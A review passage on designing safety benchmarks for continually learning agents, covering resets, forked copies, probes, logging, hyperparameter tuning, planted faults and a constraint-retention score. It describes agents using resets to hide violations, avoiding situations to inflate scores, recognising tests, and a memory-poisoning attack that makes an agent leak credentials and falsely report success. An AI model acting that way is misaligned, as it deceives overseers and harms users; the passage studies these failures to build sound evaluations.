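Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 only moves the threshold to 6,905 steps and makes learning harder. When Wan and colleagues tried this change on a walking humanoid, the four algorithms lost between 42% and 75% of their margin over random movement. Performance also fell on most other tasks, although three of the four algorithms scored higher on Swimmer. Subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

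Some learners have a cut-off in the update rule instead. Sharma and colleagues found that SAC got much worse at learning to control a running robot as they stretched the interval between resets from 1,000 steps to 200,000. They largely fixed this by making the learner ignore everything after the current reward at every thousandth step. The fix didn't work for a simulated fish that had to reach a target, because the fish also needed to get away from the target to practise again. Anyone judging a benchmark result should ask about such cut-offs, since they won't appear in the description of the environment.

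Average reward per step also hides a single harm. In a lifetime of two million steps, a harm of 1,000 lowers the average by only 0.0005. EARL, a suite of robot tasks by Sharma and colleagues, defines its lifetime score as the limit of this average as the lifetime grows, and a single harm has no effect on that limit. Whether an average reflects a spill depends on how the designer records it. If the cost is 90 for every step the mug lies flat, the average cost approaches 90 when the mug stays down. If the simulator logs the spill once, as an event, the average approaches zero. A constraint on the average cost per step has the same problem, so for one-off harms the constraint should limit a count or a total.

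### Agents that restore the world themselves

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to reduce manual resets by having the agent do the resetting. It trains a forward policy to do the task and, alongside it, a reset policy to return everything to the starting state. Before the agent carries out an action proposed by the forward policy, the reset policy estimates how well it could recover afterwards. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent drops the action and heads back to the starting state. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, the agent requests a manual reset.

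A simulated arm that pushed a puck reached the same final reward with half as many manual resets as under the usual procedure. A running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many and ended up with more reward, partly because it spent less time in places it couldn't leave. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task.

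This is close to a safety mechanism, since it treats an action as safe if the agent can undo it. But Eysenbach and colleagues concede that an agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. For a household robot, that first visit may be the accident the test was meant to rule out. The method also counts every manual reset as equally bad, although, as they point out, a broken wine glass is worse than a block pushed out of reach. Outside a simulator, the robot has to judge from its sensors whether it has restored the starting state, and it may well conclude that it has when the mug is upright but the carpet is still wet.

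EARL tested several methods that alternate in this way, with a manual reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. A robot with ordinary resets scored a perfect 1.0 at inserting a peg, while the best method without them scored 0.02. But the best of the alternating methods scored 0.98 at bringing a mug to a coaster, compared with 0.80 for the robot with ordinary resets.

*Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL* (Patil, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) introduced RISC, a method that closed much of the gap. RISC also alternates between heading for the goal and returning to the start, but it can switch direction early when it estimates a high chance of reaching its current target. This leaves more time to practise what it hasn't mastered. Its update rule also keeps estimating future reward across each switch, and performance dropped significantly without this feature. RISC equalled or beat the best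 earlier methods on three of four EARL tasks. On the peg task and a door-closing task, it did at least as well as an agent with ordinary resets.

RISC takes the opposite approach to safety from *Leave no Trace*, which backs away from places it might not return from. Patil and colleagues warn that their agent explores more aggressively and could get stuck where some states are irreversible, but none of the environments they used has such states. A benchmark without them can therefore rank the more aggressive method first without measuring the damage it might do in a house full of breakable things.

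### Choosing when to intervene

Resets are useful because they let a tester compare two agents from the same starting conditions as often as necessary. Without resets, two household robots that start in identical homes soon face different conditions, because each moves and breaks different things. A difference in their scores may then come from the homes. Resets also divide two million steps into 4,000 episodes, each a separate chance to see a spill.

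The other argument for resets is that some states have no exit. For their reset-free tests, Wan and colleagues chose only tasks in which a robot can get from almost any state to any other, and they increased the range of the walker's leg joints so that it could recover after flipping over. This was sound, because no algorithm can guarantee a good policy in a world with permanent traps. But safety tests need to include permanent changes, such as a broken mug, so they can't simply reuse these environments.

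With no resets at all, every consequence stays in the record, but one early accident can ruin the rest of the test. If the robot falls down the stairs on day 3 of 300 and can't get up, the remaining 297 days add almost no information about how safely it behaves.

Rare resets limit that waste. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a person could reasonably intervene every few hours or days, which they equate to 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps. If a reset happens at random with probability $\varepsilon$ per step, a harm that takes $d$ steps to appear will do so before the next reset with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^d$. For the penalty 688 steps away, this is about 50% when $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 1,000 and 93% when it is 1 in 10,000. A designer who can estimate how long the relevant harms take to appear can use this formula to choose a reset rate.

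The tester could also let the agent decide when to reset. Wan and colleagues gave their robots an extra output that set the probability of a reset at each step. In many cases the robots did about as well as with preset resets. With the walking humanoid, however, all four algorithms did considerably worse, and one scored lower than random movement with preset resets. In a safety benchmark, the agent may also learn to use resets to hide violations, since an arm that has just knocked over a mug can stop the penalty of 90 per step by requesting one. The log should keep the violation whatever happens afterwards and record each request as a separate event.

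A large enough penalty for resets discourages agents from overusing them. Wan and colleagues trained walking robots in a simulator that put them back on their feet after a fall and deducted 10 from their reward. With SAC, a humanoid trained to maximise reward including what it earned after a reset fell about 164 times in 10,000 steps, while one trained to maximise reward only up to the reset fell 1.4 times on average. The first humanoid still earned more reward, 8.0 per step against 6.2, because it moved aggressively despite the falls. In a second experiment, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 cut SAC's falls from about 215 to 2, with hardly any change in reward before the penalty was deducted. However, a few combinations of robot and algorithm had more resets at the higher penalty. A penalty also can't replace a constraint, because enough reward can still outweigh a fall.

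These options are all easier to handle if the designer separates rescuing the agent from repairing the world. AgarCL already does a version of this: a cell that gets eaten comes back small while the arena keeps running. In the household test, a person could carry the robot back up the stairs, at a recorded penalty, and leave the broken mug on the floor. This frees the robot, but the damage can still affect everything that follows. For a safety benchmark this looks like the best default, though it doesn't restore the equal starting conditions that make comparisons fair. A tester can recover some of those conditions by testing forked copies of the agent and its world while the original lifetime continues.

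Meinert and colleagues treat a boundary as real only if the agent or its learning rule depends on the boundary signal, or if the reset restores a state, allows repeated sampling or erases earlier consequences. Someone judging an existing benchmark can therefore largely ignore whether its documentation uses the word "episode". A year-long run saved as 365 daily files has no real boundaries by this definition, as long as a mug broken in one file is still broken when the next begins.

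## Measuring an agent that learns from being measured

To check whether the household robot still keeps clear of mugs, a tester could put one in the hallway every Monday. This wouldn't change a robot that had stopped learning, but one that is still learning also learns from the test. It may get better at avoiding mugs, in which case the test fixes the fault it was meant to detect. Or it may learn that a mug in the hallway means a test, and avoid mugs only there.

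A probe is a test built to reveal one property of an agent at a given time. Learning from probes does no harm if the tester wants to measure learning. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), for example, gives AI systems long series of related problems, such as questions about a database, on which they should improve by using what they learned earlier. But a safety tester wants to know how the agent would have behaved if nobody had tested it. The tester can probe the agent during its lifetime, probe a copy of it, or only watch it.

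### Probes during the lifetime

The tester sets up the probe in the agent's usual environment, records what the agent does, then removes the probe and lets the agent continue its ordinary work. This method doesn't require a copy of the agent, so it works on a physical robot in a real house.

A few probes can still have a large effect. A 500-step probe in every 10,000 steps makes up only 5% of the robot's experience, but it is the robot's only experience of mugs in the hallway if nobody else leaves one there.

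The tester can pause learning during the probe. *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2022), for example, uses separate blocks for training a game-playing agent and for evaluating it. The pause has to cover everywhere experience can accumulate, including written notes and the replay buffer, a store of past experiences from which many algorithms keep learning. If a probe enters the buffer, the agent may train on it a week later. Pausing learning also doesn't undo the probe's effects on the world. A mug broken during the probe stays broken, and if the tester sweeps up the pieces, the robot sees the damage disappear.

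In a simulator, the tester can measure how much the probes change the robot's behavior. The tester starts forty copies of the robot from the same saved state, probes twenty of them every week, leaves the other twenty alone, and gives all forty the same test at the end of their lifetimes. If the probed robots tip fewer mugs, they have been learning from the probes.

### Forked copies

A forked copy is a duplicate of the agent and its environment, made for testing. The tester pauses the simulation, saves its complete state and loads that state a second time to create the copy. The tester then runs the probe in the copy, records the result and deletes the copy. The original continues from the moment of the pause.

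The saved state has to include the weights, the learning algorithm's internal running averages, the replay buffer, the notes, the state of the random-number generator and the position of every object in the house. For language-model agents, much of this is a software problem. *SCLATE* (2026), a platform for training and testing these agents, preserves an agent's session state when the sealed software container it runs in restarts. It can also turn evaluation runs into training data, a feature that a safety tester would have to switch off.

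Testing a forked copy protects the original agent only if nothing from the test reaches the original. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) describes a procedure for deciding which updates a robot should accept. It keeps audit results out of the learning loop and uses fresh environments once a candidate update is fixed. Engineers can also carry test results back to the original. If they adjust it after every bad result, they gradually fit it to the probes, even if they never reuse a tested copy.

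A tester can copy the agent and switch off the copy's learning to see how the agent behaves now, or leave learning on to also see how quickly it would adapt to the situation. The tester can make both copies from the same moment, or make a hundred and give each a different probe, so that no probe affects another. Copies can still recognise a test if the probe looks artificial, but they can't build up experience of earlier tests.

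The main weakness of forks is that they are usually short. A copy that runs for an hour can't reveal harm that takes a week to develop. But longer forks soon require much more simulation. If the tester forks a two-million-step lifetime every 10,000 steps, running each of the 200 copies for 1,000 steps adds 10% to the simulation, while running each for 100,000 steps adds ten times the length of the lifetime. A sensible compromise is to make many short forks and a few that run for a large part of a lifetime.

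A physical robot can't be forked. The tester can copy its software into a simulator, but not its worn gripper. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of humanoid robots that improve after deployment, points out that a simulated check is only as reliable as its model of the robot, and that the model becomes less accurate as the hardware wears. The simulated gripper may hold a mug that the real one would drop. The survey describes a tool, GaussGym, that can build a realistic replica of a site from phone scans, but this doesn't make the model of the gripper more accurate.

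### Tracing a change to one memory

A pair of forks can also help find the cause of a failure. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs to identify which stored memory misled a language-model agent. In its example, an agent booking a flight retrieves five memories, including a harmless one that looks suspicious and a routine-looking one that contains an attacker's payment address. The agent sends the user's credentials to that address and reports a successful booking. A tester reading the memories would probably blame the wrong one.

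DriftGuard restores the state just before an action and lets the agent continue with its memories unchanged. It then restores the same state and has a language model rewrite one memory, removing any suspected harmful instruction but keeping the harmless facts. The agent continues with the same model, tools, environment and random seed. In the booking example, only rewriting the memory that contains the payment address prevents the leak.

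For each pair, DriftGuard records whether the agent's next action changed, whether a successful attack disappeared, whether a rule violation disappeared, and whether a failed task now succeeded. Two runs can still differ by chance, so Pan and colleagues make three pairs for each memory and take the majority yes-or-no answer on each measure. They discard pairs in which the rewriting left the suspected cause in place or damaged useful content.

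With four memories at each action, this takes twelve altered replays per action, each continuing to the end of the task. That is feasible in a laboratory but too slow during live use, so Pan and colleagues train a smaller model to predict the four answers from what is available before the action. On three benchmarks of poisoned memories, with three different agents, this model detected between 48% and 73% of the harmful memories while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. On the hardest benchmark, about 4% of the memories were harmful for one of the agents, and the model detected 55% of them. At those rates, only about one in five flagged memories would be harmful. The model's accuracy is also measured against the replay results, so it does not show how accurate the replays are.

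The replay method has three gaps that matter for lifelong agents. If two notes each tell the robot to hurry past the coffee table, rewriting either one leaves the other in place, so the mug still falls and the method attributes the fall to neither note. To catch this, a tester would also have to rewrite notes in groups. The score also ignores cases in which rewriting a memory causes a new violation, although such a case could show that the memory had been helping the agent obey a constraint. Finally, when the agent learns by changing its weights, there is no separate record to rewrite.

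### Passive logging

In passive logging, the tester decides beforehand what to record, records it continuously and doesn't intervene. SCLATE does part of this for language-model agents, with a component that records every call to the model without changing the agent's software. Nguyen and colleagues recommend logging safety violations continuously instead of checking only at selected moments. As long as the agent can't read the log or train on it, the measurement doesn't change what the agent learns.

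A log contains only situations that arose. If no guest put a glass on the floor all year, the log has no evidence of how the robot handles one there. A log is also weak evidence of cause. If the robot knocked over more mugs in March, the reason could be an update or the resident having more visitors.

The agent also influences what goes into the log. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a robot which partly chooses its own experiences can get a misleadingly high score by avoiding situations where it would probably fail. Suppose the household robot passes the coffee table 20 times a day in its first month and tips a mug on 1% of passes, or 0.2 mugs a day. By its sixth month it passes once a day and tips a mug on 10% of passes, or 0.1 mugs a day. The daily count has halved even though the robot is ten times as likely to tip a mug on each pass.

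The log should therefore record opportunities for violations as well as the violations themselves. It should also record which tasks the robot left undone, since a robot that never enters the living room can't tidy it. Avoidance isn't always a fault, because the resident may want the robot to keep away from a table full of glasses. But if the robot avoids the table only because it is bad at passing it, the danger returns when the resident sends it there. Evaluators can test this by giving a forked copy of the robot a task that requires it to pass the table.

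The three procedures work best together. A simulated benchmark can log the whole lifetime, fork it often and use probes inside the lifetime only for the few questions that logs and forks can't answer. A test of a physical robot has to rely on logs and occasional real probes, and should report how many probes the robot has already encountered.

### Scoring the whole trajectory

Monthly forks give only snapshots, and an agent can do a lot of damage between them. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want to evaluate the trajectory of an agent's behaviour as it gains experience. They also want to vary how that experience arises. In some runs the evaluator would prescribe it, in others simulated users would react to what the agent does, and in others the agent would choose its next input. The third kind can expose the avoidance problem, which a fixed list of test cases would hide.

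Nguyen and colleagues propose four measures for such a trajectory. The adaptation rate is the inverse of the time an agent needs to recover from a change, and the transient cost is the performance it loses on the way. Suppose the robot updates itself every night and usually earns a mark of 4.0. The resident rearranges the furniture, and the next four marks are 2.0, 3.0, 3.5 and 3.9. If recovery means coming within 5% of the old mark, or at least 3.8, the robot recovers three updates after the first bad evening, so its adaptation rate is 1/3. Its transient cost is

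$$2.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 3.6.$$

A second robot with marks of 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 3.9 has the same adaptation rate but a transient cost of only 1.6. Snapshots taken before the change and after the recovery would show 4.0 and 3.9 for both robots.

The third measure is forgetting. It compares the agent's present competence $a_k(\tau)$ at each skill $k$ with the best it has ever achieved:

$$\varphi(\tau) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{k \in \mathcal{K}}\Big[\max_{\tau' \le \tau} a_k(\tau') - a_k(\tau)\Big],$$

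where $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of skills it once mastered and $\tau$ counts updates. Plotted over the whole lifetime, this would reveal a temporary loss that Continual World's forgetting score misses.

The last measure is the safety-regression rate, the share of updates at which the agent is outside its permitted limits. Like any average over an agent's lifetime, it can hide a single serious violation, so benchmark results should also include the number of violations and when they occurred. Nguyen and colleagues have only proposed these measures, and they found no benchmark for self-improving humanoids on which to report them.

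### Tuning with knowledge of the future

Before an agent starts learning, its designers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (how strongly each experience changes the weights) and how often the agent tries a random action. Researchers usually run every candidate setting for the full length of the experiment, pick the best and report its performance over that same length. The household robot can't be tuned this way, because testing each setting would take the full ten years, and those years can't be repeated.

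*Position* (Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues, 2025) calls this practice lifetime tuning and argues that it is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning. It suits a field in which learning ends once the agent has found the best policy. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2025) argues that much work on continual learning has inherited that field's foundations. Mesbahi and colleagues found that all the algorithms they tested did equally well under lifetime tuning, so the results couldn't show which were suited to continual learning. When they restricted tuning to a fraction of the lifetime, recent continual-learning algorithms beat standard ones.

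An earlier version of the work, *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes the remedy. If the agent's lifetime is $n$ steps, the designer may try each setting for only $\lfloor 0.01kn \rfloor$ steps. The designer then runs the agent with the best setting for all $n$ steps, several times, without further tuning.

One experiment used DQN, a standard algorithm in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. The agent moved a paddle to catch falling objects for 10 million steps, and two of its input values swapped places every 10,000 steps. With $k = 1$, the designers chose a setting based on 100,000 steps, which included ten swaps. The agent performed well at first, but its performance then collapsed. The designers tried three ways of choosing the setting, including one that favoured the setting whose worst run was best, but none prevented the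 collapse.

The same happened when DQN balanced a pole on a cart, although that environment never changed, so unforeseen changes can't fully explain the result. Tuning on a short trial selects settings that produce quick early progress but poor performance later. In the catching task, tuning over 1% of the lifetime selected a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning over the whole lifetime selected 0.0001. In the pole task, the briefly tuned agent tried random actions 1% of the time instead of 10%.

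SAC showed a similar pattern on a simulated four-legged robot. With settings tuned briefly on walking, it learned to walk better than with the default settings, but it learned almost nothing when the task switched to running. Techniques for keeping a network able to learn often helped. Pulling the weights back towards their starting values helped DQN most in Jelly Bean World, a grid world whose rewards keep changing, but it made the four-legged robot perform worse.

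These experiments measured reward and task performance, not safety, but lifetime tuning would be at least as misleading in a safety benchmark. A designer could run fifty settings for a full lifetime each and report the one that never tipped a mug, while a real household would have to live with one of the fifty without knowing in advance which was safe. Benchmark designers should therefore fix $k$ in advance, apply the limit to safety settings too, and publish any violations during tuning. Mesbahi and colleagues suggest a tuning period long enough for the agent to meet some of the changes ahead but not all of them.

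### Controls

Suppose the household robot starts tipping over more mugs after the resident buys a lower table. To find out whether learning caused this, the tester needs a frozen agent, a copy from the first day that has not learned since. If the frozen agent tips over just as many mugs in a fork of the present house, the new table is the likelier cause. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for software that plans a car's movements, compares every update with the starting version in this way. It also counts the cases that got worse, which an average can hide when other cases improve, and repeats the training with another random seed to distinguish chance variation from the effect of update order.

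It is also useful to compare the agent with one retrained from scratch under the present conditions. *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent* compares its agent's reward with that of an expert trained on one task until it stops improving. A safety tester can compare costs in the same way. If a new robot trained in the house as it is now avoids the mugs, the old robot probably tips them because of its history. If the new robot tips them too, the rule may be hard to follow beside that table.

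Task boundaries and probes should stay hidden, or the agent can change its behaviour in response to a signal it wouldn't get in a home. They should also come at irregular times, because an agent could learn to expect a change every 10,000 steps without being told. Testing one lifetime is not enough, because the result may depend on the order of events. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) explains that the evaluators of L2M, a research programme on lifelong learning, specified multiple lifetimes for this reason. They also found that no single metric could cover everything they wanted to test.

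None of these controls shows whether the benchmark would notice a failure. For that, the tester needs planted failures, which are faults put into an agent on purpose. An engineer could alter some forked copies so that the robot ignores a mug on 5% of passes, mix them with unaltered copies and hand them to a tester who doesn't know which is which. If the benchmark gives each copy 20 independent chances to tip a mug, it will catch the fault with probability

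$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

For a fault that appears on 1% of passes, the detection rate is only 18%. A clean result on this benchmark would therefore be weak evidence that an agent has no small faults, and the benchmark's designers should publish the detection rate for each fault size. The unaltered copies show how often the benchmark raises a false alarm, which becomes more likely with repeated checks.

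Some faults should also begin months into the lifetime, some should appear only when the resident is out, and one should make the robot avoid the coffee table instead of learning to pass it safely. The agent is still learning, so it may unlearn a planted fault before the test reaches it. The engineer has to measure the fault again at the time of the test, so that the benchmark isn't marked down for missing a fault that was no longer there.

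Some copies should contain a harmless improvement. *When Validation Stops Learning* points out that a check that rejects every update blocks all the harmful ones but also stops the agent from making progress. Similarly, a benchmark that failed every robot would catch every planted fault, and we would know it was useless only because it also failed the improved copies.

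## Testing whether safety constraints are kept

Suppose the household robot learns to tidy the living room without tipping mugs, spends two months sorting laundry, and then returns to the living room. A test of constraint retention must check whether the robot still avoids tipping mugs. Coursey and colleagues came close to running such a test in three simulated worlds, where the task or the robot's body changes while the safety rule stays the same.

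### The problem and the three worlds

Their definition of safe continual reinforcement learning asks for the policy $\pi$ that earns the most reward on the current task, subject to two conditions:

$$V^{(\kappa)}_{\pi} \ge V^{(\kappa)}_{\pi^*_\kappa} - \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad C^{(\kappa)}_{\pi} \le d^{(\kappa)}.$$

Here $V^{(\kappa)}_\pi$ and $C^{(\kappa)}_\pi$ are the expected reward and cost of $\pi$ on task $\kappa$, and $\pi^*_\kappa$ is the best policy the agent found when it trained on that task. The reward condition applies to every earlier task and allows reward to drop by up to $\epsilon$. The cost condition applies to the earlier tasks and the current one, each with its own limit $d^{(\kappa)}$.

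An agent can stay within a limit and still get worse. Suppose the limit is 25 and the agent's expected cost was 2 when it left a task. If the expected cost is 24 when it returns, that is still acceptable under this definition, even though it is twelve times as high. A tester should therefore report both the cost and how much it has changed.

Two of the three environments contain running robots. HalfCheetah has a front leg and a back leg, and its reward is its forward speed minus a small penalty for large movements. It incurs a cost of 1 for every step above 3.21 metres per second. It runs intact for a million steps, loses its back leg for the next million, gets it back, then loses the front one, and so on through eight stages. Ant has four legs and a limit of 2.62 metres per second, and it loses either its front legs or its back legs. In the third environment, Safe Continual World, a robot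 arm goes through its three tasks twice beside a coffee mug.

### Eight algorithms on the running robots

Coursey and colleagues compared eight algorithms, all of which limit how far one update can change the policy. The simplest, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), ignores cost.

Three of the others are designed to keep cost under a limit. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) estimates how each update would change the expected cost and looks for one that keeps it within the limit. PPO-Lag penalises cost, and the penalty's weight rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. CPPO-PID uses a similar penalty, but also adjusts the weight for how long the cost has been too high and how fast it is rising.

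PPO+EWC and experience replay try to prevent forgetting, but they ignore cost. Experience replay takes half the data for each update from a store of the agent's last five million experiences. The remaining two, Safe EWC and CF-EWC, are Coursey and colleagues' own attempts to combine memory with safety.

The researchers tuned the algorithms on only the first one or two tasks, with half the usual training per task, partly because the designers of a deployed agent wouldn't know what tasks would come later. They reused PPO+EWC's settings for Safe EWC and CF-EWC. They then ran each algorithm through the full sequence of tasks five times with different random seeds.

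| Algorithm | HalfCheetah: reward | Forgetting | Cost | Ant: reward | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 | 2,676 | 0.001 | 1,010 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 2,689 | 0.013 | 801 |
| PPO+EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
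| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 | — | — | — |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 3,740 | 0.006 | 11,209 |

Forgetting here is the reward lost between leaving a task and returning to it, as a share of the reward gained in training. Experience replay has no results for Ant because the computer ran out of memory.

The three safe algorithms cut PPO's cost on HalfCheetah by about 90%, but CPO forgot much more than PPO did. Better memory doesn't by itself make an agent safer. On Ant, PPO+EWC forgot slightly less than PPO and earned more reward, but its cost was 20% higher. Reward on Ant comes largely from speed, so remembering how to earn it also preserves behavior that breaks the speed limit.

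Safe EWC had the lowest average cost on both robots, but not the lowest cost for every kind of damage. When HalfCheetah had no front leg, Safe EWC's cost was 359 and CPO's was 39.

### Safe EWC, CF-EWC and the failure to protect "safe" weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) works as though it attached a spring to every weight in the network. At the end of a task, the algorithm stores the weights $\theta^*$ and estimates how much each one mattered. On later tasks it adds a penalty for moving away from them:

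$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\, F_i\, (\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2.$$

$L_{\text{new}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the new task, $\lambda$ sets the stiffness of all the springs, and $F_i$ sets the stiffness of the spring on weight $i$. To estimate $F_i$, the algorithm goes through the $N$ steps of the last episode and calculates how strongly the probability of each chosen action $a_n$ in state $s_n$ depends on that weight. This gives one number $g_n$ per step, and $F_i$ is roughly the average of their squares:

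$$g_n = \frac{\partial \log \pi(a_n \mid s_n)}{\partial \theta_i}, \qquad F_i \approx \frac{g_1^2 + g_2^2 + \dots + g_N^2}{N}.$$

Safe EWC keeps these formulas but changes the reward from $r$ to $r - 5c$, where $c$ is the cost. HalfCheetah then loses 5 points for every step over the speed limit. Its reward is roughly its speed, so breaking the limit gives more reward than staying just under it only above about $3.2 + 5 = 8.2$ metres per second. The agent learns to stay under the limit because that gives more reward, and the EWC penalty then keeps the weights close to the values that produce this behaviour.

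CF-EWC (the letters stand for "cost-Fisher") leaves the reward alone and changes the stiffness of the springs. It multiplies each step's contribution to $F_i$ by

$$\frac{1}{1 + c_n},$$

where $c_n$ is the cost at that step. A step without cost counts in full, while a step with the mug flat on the table, at a cost of 90, counts for 1/91. The aim is to preserve the weights behind safe behaviour and let later learning overwrite the others.

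This did not keep the agent safe. CF-EWC's cost was within about 3% of PPO+EWC's in every world. Coursey and colleagues conclude that letting an agent forget the weights associated with violations is not enough to prevent new violations.

The formulas suggest why. In CF-EWC, cost affects only the springs, so nothing in training pushes the agent towards a lower cost. Training on reward alone produces a robot that runs too fast, and the springs then hold that policy more or less firmly. Loosening a spring lets a weight move, but the next task's reward determines where it goes. The running robots' cost is also at most 1 per step, so a violation only halves that step's influence. And the same weights may affect both safe and unsafe steps, in which case the method can't protect safe behaviour without also protecting unsafe behaviour.

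In another experiment, they moved Safe EWC's penalty from the reward to the loss function, and HalfCheetah's cost rose from 393 back to 6,423. They suggest that the penalty was too weak compared with the other terms. However, the reward, forgetting, cost and standard deviations match PPO+EWC's in every published digit, and a weak penalty is unlikely to produce identical results. A more likely explanation is that the recorded cost is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the weights. Adding a constant to the loss doesn't change how training updates the weights, so this version would have trained the same way as PPO+EWC.

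### Violations when the task changes

In Safe Continual World, CPO's cost spiked when the task changed from closing the faucet to pushing the button, although the rule about the mug had not changed. It spiked again when the button task returned, four million steps after the arm was last trained on it. Coursey and colleagues take this to mean that CPO catastrophically forgets its safety constraint when the reward signal changes.

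The return visit supports that conclusion better than the first visit does. Before the first visit, the arm had never pushed the button, so it may not have learned how to get past the mug. Failing to apply a rule to a new task is a serious fault, but it is not forgetting. By the second visit, the arm had practised pushing the button under the same rule. But it had also lost some skill, as its success rate was on average 0.24 lower than at the end of the first visit, and this alone may have made it hit the mug more often, even if it had not forgotten the rule.

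Safe EWC had no comparable spike at these two moments. But in a longer plot of cost during training, violations increased at the start of new tasks for all the algorithms shown, including Safe EWC. The tables can't show any of this because neither published score measures how cost changes between visits.

### Low cost from doing nothing

The results for Safe Continual World show why a tester can't rank agents by cost alone.

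| Algorithm | Success rate | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.89 | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 0.85 | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.12 | 0.025 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 0.01 | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| PPO+EWC | 0.88 | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 0.14 | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 0.79 | 0.510 | 126,259 |

CPPO-PID had the lowest cost but completed only 1% of its tasks. The mug stands between the arm and the faucet, so an arm that never gets near the faucet is unlikely to hit the mug. CPPO-PID also had the best forgetting score, because it had almost no success to lose. Safe EWC, which looked good on the running robots, completed 14% of its tasks. Coursey and colleagues still consider it the best compromise between success, forgetting and safety, which is generous given its low success rate.

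The safety settings may explain part of this inactivity. Coursey and colleagues gave the three safe algorithms a cost limit of 25 because they considered a tilt of 25 degrees acceptable. But CPO's limit applies to cost added up over time, so tilting the mug by 25 degrees for a single step uses up the allowance. If the other two algorithms apply the limit in the same way, they too had a strong incentive to stay away from the mug. Safe EWC's penalty is five times the cost, which comes to 5 points per step for a speeding robot but 450 for an arm with a fallen mug beside it. A tester should adjust such settings for each world before concluding that a method can't be both safe and useful.

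The averages also hide a reversal on one task. PPO, which has no mechanism for limiting cost, pushed the button in every test and had a cost of only 4,296, while Safe EWC succeeded 39% of the time and had a cost of 42,172. PPO may have been safer because a skilled arm took a cleaner path past the mug. However, for six of the seven algorithms, the standard deviation of the cost across seeds and tasks was larger than the mean, so differences between two rows of this table may be due to chance.

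### A score for constraint retention

The natural measure of constraint retention is an agent's cost when it returns to a task minus its cost when it last left that task. The tester has to compare the two at equal task success, or an agent that can no longer do the task will appear to have become safer.

One way to do this is to separate successful runs from failed ones. Let $s$ be the success rate when the agent left. Let $a^+$ and $a^-$ be the average cost of its successful and failed runs at that time, and $b^+$ and $b^-$ the same averages on its return. The change in cost at equal success is then

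$$\Delta = s\,(b^+ - a^+) + (1-s)\,(b^- - a^-).$$

A positive $\Delta$ means the agent has lost some of the constraint. The formula gives successes and failures the same weight on return as when the agent left.

The household robot example shows the difference this makes, again with invented numbers. Before the robot moves to the laundry, the tester makes 100 forked copies with learning switched off, and each tidies the living room for one evening. Eighty copies finish the job and tip 8 mugs in total, while the other 20 fail and tip none. When the tester repeats the test two months later, only 20 copies finish, and they tip 6 mugs in total. The other 80 stand still for most of the evening and tip none.

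The average cost has fallen from 0.08 mugs per evening to 0.06, so the robot looks slightly safer. But a successful evening used to cost $8/80 = 0.1$ mugs and now costs $6/20 = 0.3$, so

$$\Delta = 0.8 \times (0.3 - 0.1) + 0.2 \times (0 - 0) = 0.16.$$

If the robot still finished its work as often as before, it would tip about one more mug every six evenings. The damage will show up once it relearns how to tidy, unless it relearns the rule at the same time.

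The copies should start from the same saved states of the house in both tests, so that a new table or an extra visitor can't explain the difference. Even then, the few successes after the break may come from the easiest evenings. The tester can check this by comparing only the starting states from which both versions succeeded. If there are too few successes to compare, as there would be for CPPO-PID, the benchmark should report that it couldn't measure retention instead of giving a score of zero.

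A $\Delta$ of zero also doesn't mean that an agent is safe. A robot that tipped over a mug every evening before it learned to do laundry, and still does, scores zero. This is another reason to publish the cost itself beside the change.

The frozen copies show what the robot has kept when it returns, but not how much harm it does while it readjusts. The tester should therefore also report the peak cost after a boundary, which is the highest cost in any window of fixed length during a set period after the change. Suppose the original robot tips 5, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 mugs in the eight weeks after its return, while another robot tips 1 mug a week for seven weeks and 2 in the eighth. Both tip 9 mugs in total, but their weekly peaks are 5 and 2. To see whether a peak of 5 is unusual, the tester can compare it with the worst of the eight weeks before the change.

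Peak cost also works for a task the robot has never done, where there is no earlier cost to subtract. CPO's spike on its first visit to the button would appear only in the peak cost, while the spike on its return could affect both measures. Coursey and colleagues have published their code, so someone could rerun their experiments and calculate both.

### Soft and hard limits

Coursey and colleagues use soft constraints, which limit the average cost but allow individual violations. They point out that a hard constraint, which the agent must never break, would require it never to forget the safety-critical behaviour. They leave that problem to future work.

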